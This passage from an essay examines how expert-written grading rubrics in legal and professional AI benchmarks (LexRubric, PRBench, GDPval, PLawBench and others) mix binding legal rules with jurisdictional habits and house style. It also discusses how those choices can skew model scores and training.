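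| GDPval | Former employers mostly American | 1,320, in occupations chosen with US economic data |
| APEX-Agents | 256; former employers include Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Disney | 480, a third of them in corporate law |
| Xpertbench | About 61% at leading Chinese institutions; 183 legal qualifications | 1,346 across many professions |
| LexRubric | All passed China's legal exam | 649 on Chinese law |

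LexRubric's results suggest why the match matters. GPT-5.2 earned 63.9% of the available points for reasoning and logic but only 37.8% for legal accuracy. The earlier GPT-5 had led PRBench's legal accuracy category. Perhaps GPT-5.2 reasons well about law but doesn't know enough Chinese law. Being an American model doesn't fully explain the result, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, also American, scored 60.6% for legal accuracy.

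The choice of questions may also have favoured some models. The LexRubric team flagged questions on which larger models from Alibaba's Qwen family failed to outscore smaller ones, and dropped those it couldn't repair. A Qwen model then led the legal accuracy scores. The grader was also a Qwen model, but three graders from other families ranked the models almost identically, so bias in the grader is unlikely to explain much of Qwen's lead.

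For each question, several LexRubric experts independently wrote candidate rubrics, which the team then merged. A researcher would need these drafts to measure how much rubrics by lawyers from the same jurisdiction overlap, but the paper describes only the merged rubrics.

LexRubric's experts also agreed on how an answer should handle jurisdiction. They distinguish questions that specify the legal context, questions that leave out a context that matters, and questions for which it makes no difference. This would help a Chinese rubric author avoid penalizing an answer that sensibly asks where the user lives. It wouldn't tell the author what another country's law is, and the team warns that the benchmark doesn't fully represent other legal systems.

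### Binding rules and house style

Even a rubric author with the right licence brings habits that no authority requires. Two legally correct memos can look quite different. A large law firm may want every memo to begin with a one-paragraph answer and end with a list of open issues, while a small-town lawyer's client may want half a page and a phone number.

Chen and colleagues' survey cites PRBench as an example of "domain-norm" rubrics, which derive from professional standards such as statutes or financial guidelines. PRBench's printed finance example fits this description only partly. The task is to explain how a bank can keep its liquidity coverage ratio above the legal minimum in a crisis. The ratio compares the bank's easily sold assets with the cash it would lose in 30 days of stress. The formula, which comes from regulation, is worth 10 of the rubric's 124 positive points. Most of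 the other points are for planning for the crisis in a particular way, including 7 for assigning each step to a named role, such as the collateral team. Another bank could organize this differently without breaking a rule.

The New Hampshire rubric has a similar criterion with a much larger effect. It treats any mention of pretrial motions or defences, such as suppressing evidence or the right to a speedy trial, as "critically detrimental". The author may have considered them a distraction from the main argument. Another defence lawyer might mention them so that nobody overlooks one before a deadline. This is a disagreement about strategy, but the criterion appears on the same list as the binding rulings.

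Citations are harder to classify. In one LexRubric example, an answer correctly ranks three creditors with claims on the same car and earns 26 points, but it earns nothing on three criteria that require article numbers from China's Civil Code. A lawyer needs those numbers to check the answer, but a car owner may only want to know who gets paid first.

*PLawBench* (2026), another Chinese legal benchmark, limits formal presentation to less than 10% of the weight in its document-drafting tasks. Its criteria require both the statutory format and formal wording without idioms. A court might reject a document for being in the wrong format but is unlikely to do so because of an idiom.

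Other projects limit style criteria in different ways. Only 3% of ProfBench's criteria concern style, and some of its tasks specify a style in the question. One user asks for an investment memo that is mostly text, so a criterion that penalizes an answer full of tables would enforce the user's wishes. Vidgen and colleagues include only criteria that an answer must meet for the task to be complete, about four per task. For a fifth of the tasks, experts who had neither written nor reviewed them did the work from scratch, which also tested whether the rubric was fair. This is a stronger check than reading a finished rubric, because the new expert may find a legitimate solution that the rubric's author didn't expect.

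House style can affect a score even when no written criterion mentions it. In GDPval, experts compare pieces of work and choose the better one, and they often consider structure, format and appearance as well as correctness. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. Some of the disagreements in the other 29% could come from differences in taste, but you can't tell which ones from the rankings alone.

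The job a benchmark tests can also determine the style it rewards. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the work of a "big law associate", a junior lawyer at a large firm. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), many legal benchmarks that rely on expert assessment come from industry and aren't fully public, including BigLaw Bench from the legal AI company Harvey. Outsiders therefore can't check how many of the criteria in such a benchmark reflect the law and how many reflect large firms' preferences.

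A developer could ask rubric writers to label each criterion with its source, which might be a binding rule, the user's request or professional habit. A law firm training its own assistant may want to keep all three kinds. For a model that serves the public, the developer could drop the criteria based on habit or apply them only when a user asks for that style. A low weight wouldn't be enough, because GRPO magnifies even a one-point criterion about headings when the answers differ only on that criterion.
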